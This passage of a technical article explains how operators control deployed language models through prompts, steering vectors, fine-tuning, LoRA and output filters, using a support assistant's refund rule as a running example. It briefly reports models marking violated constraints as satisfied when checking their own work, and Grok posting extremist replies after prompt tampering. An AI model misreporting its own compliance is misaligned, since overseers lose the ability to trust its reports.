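# Costs and dependability of methods for controlling deployed language models

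## What controlling a deployed model requires

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes a reply to any input. Companies build such models into coding assistants, search tools and customer support. The company that runs the product, the operator, nearly always wants more specific behaviour than the model shows by default. For example, a bank may want the model to avoid giving investment advice, and a publisher may want it to follow the house spelling. Control means making a deployed model show or avoid a specified behaviour.

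An online shop might use a customer-support assistant that handles one million requests a day. The assistant must keep a formal tone and must never promise a refund, which only staff may grant. Tone is a matter of degree, and a few chatty replies do little harm, but the refund rule is strict because one sentence can commit the shop to a payment. If one request in fifty touches on refunds, the assistant has 20,000 chances a day to break the rule. A control that works on 99.9% of them still lets through 20 promises a day, or about 7,300 a year.

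### From text to output tokens

The software around a model first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer reads the running vector for each token and adds something to it, and engineers call that running vector the residual stream. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Because of them, the vector for "refund" differs between "I want a refund" and "I do not want a refund". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, write the attention step as

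xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₗₕ aₗₕ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗₕ is the output of attention head h in that layer, and Qₗₕ is a block of weights that converts this output back to the size of the residual stream. The equation leaves out the second half of the layer, which transforms each token's vector separately.

Training fixes Q, which stays the same for every customer. The model computes x and a anew for each text, and such values are called activations. Because layers pass on their results by addition, an engineer can add her own vector at the same point, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

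After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats for each new token. This process contains no line of code for formality or refunds that an engineer could edit. Most controls therefore shift probabilities, and they rarely reduce the probability of an unwanted output to zero.

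### Four places to act

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), an open-source toolkit from IBM, sorts controls by where they act. Here, p denotes the unmodified model, θ its weights and x the prompt.

- An input control replaces x with an altered prompt σ(x). The usual form is a system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's messages in every conversation.
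- A control on the weights replaces θ with new weights θ′. Fine-tuning does this by training the finished model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. A cheaper form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two small matrices and leaves the original weights as they were.
- A control on the activations leaves x and θ alone and inserts hooks, small pieces of code that change the activations in mid-computation. The commonest adds a steering vector, which pushes the output towards a behaviour. The steering strength is the number that multiplies the vector first.
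- An output control applies a function d to what comes out. It can rule out certain tokens, choose among several candidate replies, or hold back a finished one.

The shop could use all four: a system prompt that demands formality and forbids refunds, a LoRA trained on its best staff replies, a steering vector for formal tone, and a filter that blocks any reply promising a refund. Engineers can add a detector to any of these to control when it acts. One type of detector is the probe, a small classifier trained to identify a property of the conversation from the model's activations. Miehling and colleagues use "steering" for every lightweight control, while most other authors use it only for changes to activations.

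What an operator needs varies greatly with where the control is applied. The table covers what is needed to build a control, but testing one requires further examples, whatever the method.

| Place and typical control | Access | Labelled examples | Training run | Prior analysis of internals | Extra computing per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: system prompt | Hosted service is enough | None | None | None | The model processes the instructions each time; caching reduces this |
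| Weights: fine-tuning, LoRA | Own copy, or a hosted service that sells fine-tuning | Many demonstrations or preference ratings | Yes | None | None, or very little |
| Activations: steering vector from examples | Own copy | From a couple of pairs to many hundreds | No weight updates, but a pass over the examples | Choice of layer and strength | One addition per token at the chosen layer; sometimes slower serving software |
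| Activations: feature from a sparse autoencoder | Own copy | None to train it, but billions of recorded activations | Yes, of a separate network, unless a public one exists | Search for the right feature among thousands | As for a steering vector |
| Output: format limits, filters, reranking | Hosted service is enough for filters and for formats it offers; finer control needs token probabilities | None for a fixed rule; many for a learned scorer | None for a fixed rule; yes for a learned scorer | None | From almost nothing for a word list to several full replies for reranking |

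The sparse autoencoder in the fourth row is a separately trained network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large set. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

An operator's choice of control methods usually depends first on its access to the model. Most operators rent a model from a provider, send it text and get text back. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes text as the only control channel that such users have. It also argues, with tests on three open-weight models, that steering moves the residual stream into states that no prompt can produce. A prompt may still lead to the same reply, which is all that the operator's customers see. An operator that rents a model can apply a steering vector only if the provider allows it. The blogger Goedecke points out that only OpenAI could find or expose one for GPT-5.5. In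 2024, Anthropic let selected developers try a subset of Claude's internal features, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*.

Providers also decide whether customers who rent a model may change its weights, and they sometimes change what they offer. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and active existing customers lose the right to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model, normally with at least six months' notice. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, by contrast, list fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 20, 2026, ten days after Google announced general availability of a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning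 in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose version number dates it to March 2024. An operator who wants to fine-tune may well have to accept an older model or run an open one.

Adding a vector to an open model takes almost no arithmetic, but the hooks require software that exposes the model's internals. Miehling and colleagues built their toolkit on Hugging Face's transformers library for that reason, and they acknowledge that it is much slower than serving software such as vLLM. A plug-in that adds hooks to vLLM appeared in 2026, so this slowdown may not last.

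### What "training-free" means

Papers on steering often advertise their methods as training-free, but these methods can still need labelled data. Wang and colleagues define such methods as ones that change behaviour "without updating any model parameters", and the first of their three stages is to collect activations from a labelled dataset.

IDEEA, which picks a different steering direction for each input, leaves the language model's weights unchanged but involves nearly everything else that people associate with training. To test truthfulness, Wang and colleagues set aside half the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark for development. They used 80% of that half to fit a linear classifier for every attention head, of which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about a thousand, and the remaining 20% to select the heads whose classifiers best separated true answers from false ones. They then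 grouped the activations at each head into clusters, matched the clusters into pairs, and searched over the number of heads, the number of clusters and the steering strength. For another test, on social behaviour in a money-splitting game, they found no good dataset, so they wrote contrasting character descriptions and had a model generate 200 responses per trait.

A "training-free" control takes less computing time to build than fine-tuning does, but testing whether it works takes just as much. By their estimate, collecting the activations for a 7-billion-parameter model takes five minutes on one graphics processor and is done once, while fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes for every configuration that an engineer wants to try. Reproducing all their reported experiments takes roughly 1,200 processor-hours, mostly to generate test replies, which fine-tuning would also require.

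Papers on steering use "training" in two senses: some reserve it for changes to the model, while others count any fitting to data. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) uses "training-free" in its subtitle for contrastive activation addition, a method that derives a steering vector from contrast pairs, which are two texts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they show the target behaviour. Miehling and colleagues say that this method's vector must be learned before use, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that most steering methods learn from paired samples.

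*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work used anywhere from two to hundreds of prompt pairs to build a steering vector, with gains levelling off after about 80 to 100 pairs per behaviour. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) uses far more, computing each direction from 900 positive and 900 negative examples and typically training the accompanying gates on another 100 per behaviour. For the shop, a hundred pairs of formal and casual replies would not take long to write, but pairs for the refund rule are harder. "I will refund you" and "I will pass on your refund request" differ by more than the promise, and a vector built from them may also pick up the other differences.

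### Four meanings of "dependable"

Per-input reliability is the share of single inputs on which a control moves behaviour the intended way. It can vary between controls with the same average effect, though a vendor or a paper may call a control dependable because that average is good. Suppose that judges score replies for formality from 1 to 10 and a control raises the mean by two points. If every reply gained two points, per-input reliability is 100%. If 80% of replies gained three points and 20% lost two, it is 80%.

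Both numbers describe the test set. Retention is the share of the measured effect that remains when conditions change, for instance when customers write in another language or the operator rewrites the system prompt. A control that scores well on all of these measures can still have side effects, which are unintended changes in fluency, ability, relevance or safety. For example, an assistant that declines to discuss refunds will never promise one, but it also can't help customers who want to return a faulty product. Wang and colleagues saw a milder side effect when they applied an older steering method for truthfulness to Llama 2. True answers rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, while informative answers fell from 63.0% to 54.9%, a drop that a test of truthfulness alone would have missed. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because results varied widely between test runs.

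For tone, the average is close to what the shop cares about, but it can be inflated. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that some prompts, such as a request to summarise an academic paper, yield a formal tone without any control. A test that counts those replies as successes overstates the control's effect. The same paper finds that the useful range of steering strengths varies substantially with the concept, the prompt and the method; on two small models, vectors from one method needed about twenty times the strength of vectors from another. The shop has to choose a single setting for all its traffic, so some customers will get stilted replies while others notice no change.

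For the refund rule the average is close to worthless. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the best account of why. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide the reliability of AI agents, models that take actions through software tools, into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their subject is whole agents and not the controls on them, but two of their measures carry over well. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1, which is very nearly retention. Safety is

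1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of the violations)

They deliberately leave this number out of their overall score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average score, so they treat safety as a hard constraint.

Consistency is easier to misread, because an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues compute consistency for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the success rate over five identical runs, so both agents score 1. If one phrasing always led the shop's assistant to promise a refund, the assistant would be perfectly consistent on that phrasing, so repeating a test can't replace trying many different inputs.

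Their results suggest that models breaking the refund rule is a realistic worry. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. The evidence is thin in places, because the study used 26 tasks and relied on a language model to judge violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) agrees that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, it adds two dimensions: whether the systems can recover and whether people can govern them.

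### Eight criteria for comparing methods

Choosing between methods involves more than dependability. Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria that make a useful checklist. Reliability means stable behaviour across repeated trials, varied inputs and changing conditions within one domain. Generalisation means that the change carries over to settings absent from training, and specificity means that it leaves other behaviour alone. Compute efficiency and data efficiency describe how much compute and data the method uses. Composability means that several controls can be combined without harmful interference, usability means that the method is easy to apply and evaluate, and reversibility means that the change can be undone.

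They then rate each method. In the selection below, + means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, − means that studies regularly report a limitation or cost, and 0 means that the evidence is mixed, limited or dependent on the task.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity | Compute | Data | Composability | Usability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
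| Full fine-tuning | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | − | + |
| Steering from contrasting examples | + | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Steering by optimisation | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Steering with sparse autoencoders | 0 | + | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |

Ostermann and colleagues based these ratings on other people's papers, not new measurements, and call them "indicative rather than definitive". That caveat matters most in the reliability column, where full fine-tuning and steering from contrasting examples both get a plus. Steering earned its plus in tests on data similar to the examples used to build the vector, which is a weaker test than their own definition of reliability requires. They also give LoRA a plus for composability, although they describe combining several LoRAs cleanly as challenging.

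The comparison omits output controls, so it cannot help the operator decide whether the shop should filter its replies. None of the eight criteria measures how severe a rare failure is. The operator can use the table to shortlist methods for the formal tone, but for the refund rule she needs a count of failures on realistic requests, which the table's plus signs do not provide.

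## Control the model with instructions and output rules

System prompts and output rules are the quickest controls to set up, and an operator can have a first version of either running in an afternoon. A system prompt only makes bad replies less likely, while an output rule can block any bad reply that a program can recognise.

### How a system prompt acts

The model processes the system prompt and the customer's messages as one text. Developers train the model to give the system prompt extra weight, using conversations that open with one, but no mechanism enforces the instructions.

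Their influence travels through the attention heads. Each head computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, and converts the matches into weights:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the residual stream. The model repeats this for every token it writes, so a refund rule at the top of the conversation can affect the last sentence of a reply as directly as the first.

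The attention weights always add up to 1, so an instruction shares them with the rest of the conversation. If a 60-token system prompt matched the query no better than the surrounding text, it would get 10% of the weight in a 600-token conversation and 1% in a 6,000-token one. Trained heads are more selective. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so a token whose score is higher by 3 gets about twenty times the weight, and an instruction can still get a large share in a long conversation.

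How much a system prompt helps varies by model. When *One Battle After Another* (2025) removed the system prompt from its test of long conversations, Gemini 3 Pro kept following instructions for nearly five fewer turns, while Llama 4 did slightly better.

Worked examples in the prompt act through the same attention step. A sample message with an ideal reply gives the model a pattern to continue, which helps when the behaviour is hard to describe, such as the right level of formality. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that examples made models keep to a requested layout more closely but did little for their reasoning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which examples also made models less sensitive to wording. For the refund rule, the most useful examples are probably cases that come close to breaking the rule, such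 as an angry customer who demands her money back and a reply that offers to pass the request to staff. Models also copy accidental features of the examples, so if all three sample replies open with "Dear customer", many real replies will too.

A long system prompt need not be slow. In most language models each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the keys and values of the system prompt don't depend on what the customer writes next. The server can compute them once, keep them in memory and reuse them for every conversation that begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching, and *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) gives it as one reason why the serving engines vLLM and SGLang are fast. New tokens must still attend to the stored ones, so a long instruction always adds some computation. The server can also reuse the stored keys and values only up to the first token that differs.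 If the shop puts the time or the customer's name on the first line, the server can reuse almost nothing, so such details belong at the end.

### Rewording changes single answers more than averages

Two requests with the same meaning can get different results. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured this with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose rules a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". They wrote nine variants of each prompt and counted each group of ten as passed only if the model satisfied every prompt in it. GPT-5, the best of 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

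The drop looks worse than it is, because passing all ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each variant, it would pass only about 66% of the groups. Its actual score is higher, which suggests that its failures cluster on certain hard requests. Rephrasing alone lowered the scores least. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of the groups of four that contained only rephrasings, and 86.5% of those whose variants added a compatible instruction. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

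In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in twelve prompt templates. With a common scoring method that compares the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model instead judged whether each answer had the correct meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human raters largely agreed with that model's judgments.

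In the same human ratings, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates. For the other 27%, at least one wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Similarly, in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) traced 54% of the variability on single examples to the interaction between the wording and the particular example, and found that one wording is rarely the best for every example.

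This limits what an operator can achieve by refining the system prompt. A new wording may raise the average score but break some requests that used to work, so the operator needs to compare the two versions request by request. Adding rules carries a similar risk. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports mixed evidence on their stability and cites studies in which outputs became less stable when guidelines were added or reordered. The operator also can't control how customers word their requests.

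### What happens in long conversations

A model may follow the system prompt at first and depart from it later in the conversation, which researchers call drift. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), the user asked for every reply to begin with the letter r. The model complied in its first reply but had stopped by its fourth, when its own earlier text had "buried" the instruction.

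Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found that models can break instructions they still remember. His benchmark, DriftBench, consists of 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints such as a budget or a minimum sample size. Seven models wrote a proposal for each brief and then revised it over six turns while the user pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints. Recall was nearly perfect. The conversations were also short, so the brief was never far back.

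The proposals nevertheless departed from constraints that the models had just recited. The measured rate depends heavily on which model judges. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, GPT-5.4, the best model, departed from the constraints in 7.9% of pressured runs, and Llama-3.3-70B, the worst, in 93.4%. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. As judge, GPT-5.4 scored the same runs about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 4, which moved many of them across the cut-off because most runs were very close to it. Pressure lowered adherence by a similar amount under both judges.

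Opus rated nine in ten of these failures as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. Human raters were harsher and found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure. The human figures come from only 109 runs, but they are probably the best guide to how often a reader would object. Encouragingly for the shop, models departed from prohibitions least often (2.5%). They departed from resource limits most often (19.8%).

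Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. At each turn they compared the test model's probabilities for the next token, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, given the same conversation. Their measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

which sums over all possible tokens y and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Over eight or so turns, D fluctuated around a steady level, which they call a context equilibrium. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge's ratings of the replies rose by 16% to 27%.

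Their evidence that a force pulls the model back is weaker than it sounds. They fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD, found that b was negative, and took −a/b as the equilibrium. But the same fit would give b = −1 if D varied randomly around a fixed average with no pull, and several of their estimates are close to −1. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium even rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. Also, in the more realistic of their two tests, the models played the customers rather than the assistant.

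Both studies found that drift does not have to keep growing. When Opus rescored every turn for two DriftBench models, Gemini Flash-Lite's failure rate rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, then more slowly to 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21.1%. The studies differ on whether the resulting level of drift is acceptable, partly because they measure different things. A model's distance from GPT-4.1 can stay steady even if the model breaks the same rule at every turn. The studies also differ on reminders. Kruthof had models go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4, which cut Qwen3-235B's failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but barely changed Llama-3.3-70B's, which went from 93.4% to 92.1%.

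Pressure from the user seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) set one lasting rule at the start of a conversation and followed it with related questions that never challenged it. Across seven models, the share of answers that satisfied both the question and the rule was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Here, too, the model could restate the rule in 70 of the 79 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone produced 47 of the 79. Older data are consistent with this. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" nine times in a row, and its accuracy on maths questions fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they only repeated the question, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

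Zhu and Yuan found that restating the rule before each answer recovered 62% of the lost compliance and lengthened the text by 13%. But when the user had changed the rule and the reminder had not been updated, models enforced the old rule in 74.3% of cases. The shop's refund rule never changes within a conversation, so software can safely repeat it. Reminders may be more necessary for tone, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned personas fade over a dialogue towards the model's default manner.

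### One edit reaches every conversation

Changing a system prompt takes minutes and needs no new model, but mistakes spread just as fast. This happened twice in 2025 to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. On May 14, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

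In July the same account posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had brought back old instructions. The instructions told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours and the underlying language model was not at fault.

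xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a prompt and not its model, but its account fits how these systems work. At a million requests a day, 16 hours of a bad prompt would mean about 670,000 replies from the shop's assistant. The shop should therefore treat its prompt like program code. A second person should review each edit, an automatic test should run before release, and a small share of traffic should get the new version first. The July update also shows that the test has to cover the full text that reaches the model, including whatever other software adds to it.

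### Constrained decoding

An output rule can act while the model is still writing. Suppose that the shop wants a label for each incoming message, so that its software can send the message to the right place. The label must follow this grammar:

- label → topic ":" action
- topic → "refund" or "delivery"
- action → "staff" or "answer"

Only four labels are possible. Before the model generates each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid label, sets the probability of all others to zero (this is called masking) and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The table shows how one label is generated, using invented probabilities and assuming that each word is a single token.

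| Step | Model's own probabilities | Allowed tokens | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure" 0.50, "refund" 0.30, "delivery" 0.10, others 0.10 | "refund", "delivery" | "refund" 0.75, "delivery" 0.25 |
| 2, after "refund" | ":" 0.90, others 0.10 | ":" | ":" 1.00 |
| 3, after "refund:" | "answer" 0.60, "staff" 0.20, others 0.20 | "answer", "staff" | "answer" 0.75, "staff" 0.25 |

Without the mask, the model would most likely have opened with "Sure" and produced output the software can't read. With it, the output is always one of the four labels. Only staff may grant refunds, so the right label here is "refund:staff", but "refund:answer" is three times as likely. The mask raised the probability of "refund:staff" from 0.054 to about 0.19 and that of "refund:answer" from 0.16 to 0.56. It guarantees the form of the output but doesn't affect whether the content is true or sensible.

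Nguyen and colleagues use this arithmetic to prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, masking divides the probability of any valid answer by the product of all the Zₜ. That product is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the probability smaller. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay fixed. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, as the shop's software would, though a person reading "Sure, this one is for staff" would accept it.

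Their experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters support the proof. With the same prompt and the same expected format, constrained output matched or beat free output. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that exclude impossible answers, such as requiring exactly eight letters when the task is to join the last letters of eight names. They attribute the losses in earlier studies to prompts with different instructions.

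Other studies found different results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON, a common data format, changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcing the format reduced the share that was also correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

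One possible reason is that masking works one token at a time, so it can force the model into a sequence it would rarely have chosen, and its predictions after that may be poor. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) summarises 2024 research that found such distortion. That doesn't explain why one 8-billion-parameter model loses 1 point and another 25, and none of these tests covers the large hosted models that most operators rent. It is therefore sensible to measure accuracy with and without enforcement on the model that will be deployed. It also helps to let the model reason in free text first and constrain only the final answer. Ray recommends this, and it added fewer than 15 tokens in the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

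Masking can't produce a formal tone, because no grammar defines one. The shop also can't prevent refund promises by masking the word "refund", because the assistant needs that word to explain the refund policy and could still write "you'll get your money back".

### Check and retry

For free text, the operator can let the model finish a draft, run a check on it and ask for another if it fails. If each draft passes with probability p, the expected number of drafts E follows from a short argument. The model always writes one draft, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives

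E = 1/p

With p = 0.8, a reply takes 1.25 drafts on average. In practice the operator limits the number of drafts. With a limit of three, 0.2³ or 0.8% of requests would still have no acceptable reply. For the shop that is 8,000 a day, so it needs a fallback such as a standard message or a member of staff. The customer also waits longer, because the software must check the whole reply before showing any of it.

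The formula assumes that every request has the same p. If half of the requests always pass and the other half pass 60% of the time, the average is still 0.8, but the expected number of drafts rises to 1.33. If 20% of requests never pass, retrying them achieves nothing. Dong and colleagues tested repeated sampling by drawing several replies to each prompt and counting the prompt as passed if any reply was correct. With three draws, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in their comparison, but the gains flattened out at about twelve draws.

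Their check was program code that tests rules such as word counts, and it makes few mistakes. A check for refund promises has to interpret language, and customers receive any promise it misses. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's 20,000 daily replies about refunds contain a promise, and that the check catches 95% of those. Customers would receive 400 promises a day without the check and about 20 with it. More retries would not reduce the 20, because those replies have already passed the check. The check would have to catch about 99.96% of promises to reduce the number to one a week.

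Language-model judges can fall far short of that. In Kruthof's human-rated sample, people found violations in 30 proposals, and the judge flagged only 5 of these with a score of 2 or lower. Asking the model to check its own work was no better. When a proposal had departed from a constraint that the model mentioned in its closing checklist, the model almost always marked the constraint as satisfied and never flagged a problem. The shop's check should do better, because spotting a promise in a short message is easier than judging a long research proposal. But the shop needs to measure the check's miss rate on real replies before relying on it.

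### Both kinds of control in the support assistant

A system prompt with three or four sample replies, plus a reminder every few turns, is probably enough to control tone. A check on tone would delay every message to prevent a harmless failure.

The refund rule needs more than an instruction. The system prompt should forbid promises and tell the assistant what to offer instead. Before replying, the model also reasons freely for a sentence or two and then produces a label from the grammar above. The shop can remove "refund:answer" from the grammar, which leaves "refund:staff" as the only label for refunds. When the model produces that label, the software sends a fixed message approved by staff and passes the case to them. Customers can't pressure the assistant into adding a promise to that message, but those with simple questions about the refund policy will have to wait for a person.

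The remaining risk is refund requests that get the wrong label. If the model mislabels 2% of them, 400 a day receive a freely written reply. At the same 2% rate as before, eight of those replies contain a promise. A check that catches 95% of promises would miss about one every two and a half days, compared with 20 a day with the check alone. This estimate assumes that the label and the check fail independently, which is probably untrue, since an oddly worded request that the model mislabels may well produce a reply that the check also gets wrong.

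## Train the behaviour into the weights

A system prompt has to accompany every request, and the customer's messages can weaken its effect. Fine-tuning puts the behaviour into the model's weights, so the assistant can, for example, write formally without being told to. But the operator needs examples, a training run and access to the weights, and has to check for unintended changes.

### From examples to release

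The shop could train its assistant's tone in six steps:

1. Collect a few thousand conversations that the best staff handled, or write new ones. Staff may grant refunds, so the shop must first remove every reply that promises one, or the assistant will learn to do the same.
2. Hold back about a tenth of the conversations for testing. Near-identical conversations belong on the same side of the split, because a model can pass a test by repeating what it saw in training.
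3. Train on the rest, and save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few steps.
4. Test the checkpoints for the target and for damage. The held-back conversations show whether the tone is right. Other tests, which the original model takes too, show whether anything else got worse, such as answers about delivery or refusals of harmful requests.
5. Release the new version to a small share of customers, then to everyone.
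6. Keep the old version ready to take over again.

### Demonstrations, preferences and distilled prompts

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, each consisting of a request x and an ideal reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. It adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives every token of the ideal reply a high probability. This suits tone, because any good staff reply demonstrates it. It suits the refund rule less well, because demonstrations never show the model what to avoid.

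Preference training uses two replies to the same request, one better than the other. A common form, direct preference optimization, reduces

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, p the model in training and p₀ the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. At the start both ratios are 1, so L is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of "I will pass on your refund request" and halves that of "I will refund you". With β = 0.1, L falls to 0.63. L depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can also fall while both replies become less likely. An extra term that directly rewards the preferred reply counteracts this. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) included such a term.

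Prompt distillation trains a model to behave as if it had a system prompt. A teacher model receives the prompt, and a student model learns to match the teacher's behaviour without it. The student can imitate replies that the teacher wrote, or it can write its own replies while the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token, so that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the second method consistently worked better when distilling medical and safety prompts into models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

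Distillation can still lose part of the prompt's effect. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) describes a system that trains a separate LoRA for each text and uses the original model when no LoRA is needed. The system did better than training all the texts into one set of weights, but worse than keeping the right text in the prompt. The shop should probably distil only instructions that rarely change, such as those on tone, and leave return deadlines in the prompt.

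Maiya and colleagues combined all three kinds of training to give small open models 11 different personas, such as sarcastic or caring. They put a description of each persona, about ten sentences long, in a teacher model's system prompt. They then did preference training on the student, using the teacher's replies as the preferred examples and the student's own replies, written without the prompt, as the rejected ones. Next, the student wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, which they used as demonstrations in a final round of supervised fine-tuning.

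### How LoRA reduces the work

A single weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains a correction:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the numbers in W. A reduces a vector x of activations to eight numbers, and B expands those back to 4,096. The correction is therefore always a combination of eight directions. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

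LoRA mainly saves memory. In a common set-up, each weight being trained needs about 16 bytes, because the software also stores its gradient and running averages of earlier gradients. A frozen weight needs only 2. For a model with 7 billion weights, full fine-tuning would take about 112 gigabytes before counting activations, while LoRA would take 14 plus a little for A and B. After training, engineers can add BA to W once, so requests run no slower, or keep it in a separate file and switch it off to undo the change.

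LoRA also needs less training data, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, though full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. The amount of data varies widely with the task. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a LoRA trained on only 72 examples to bring up a given topic. The shop would need more examples for a consistent tone across all its traffic. Someone also has to choose the rank, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of passes over the data. These choices affect safety as well as quality.

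### Few providers offer it on current models

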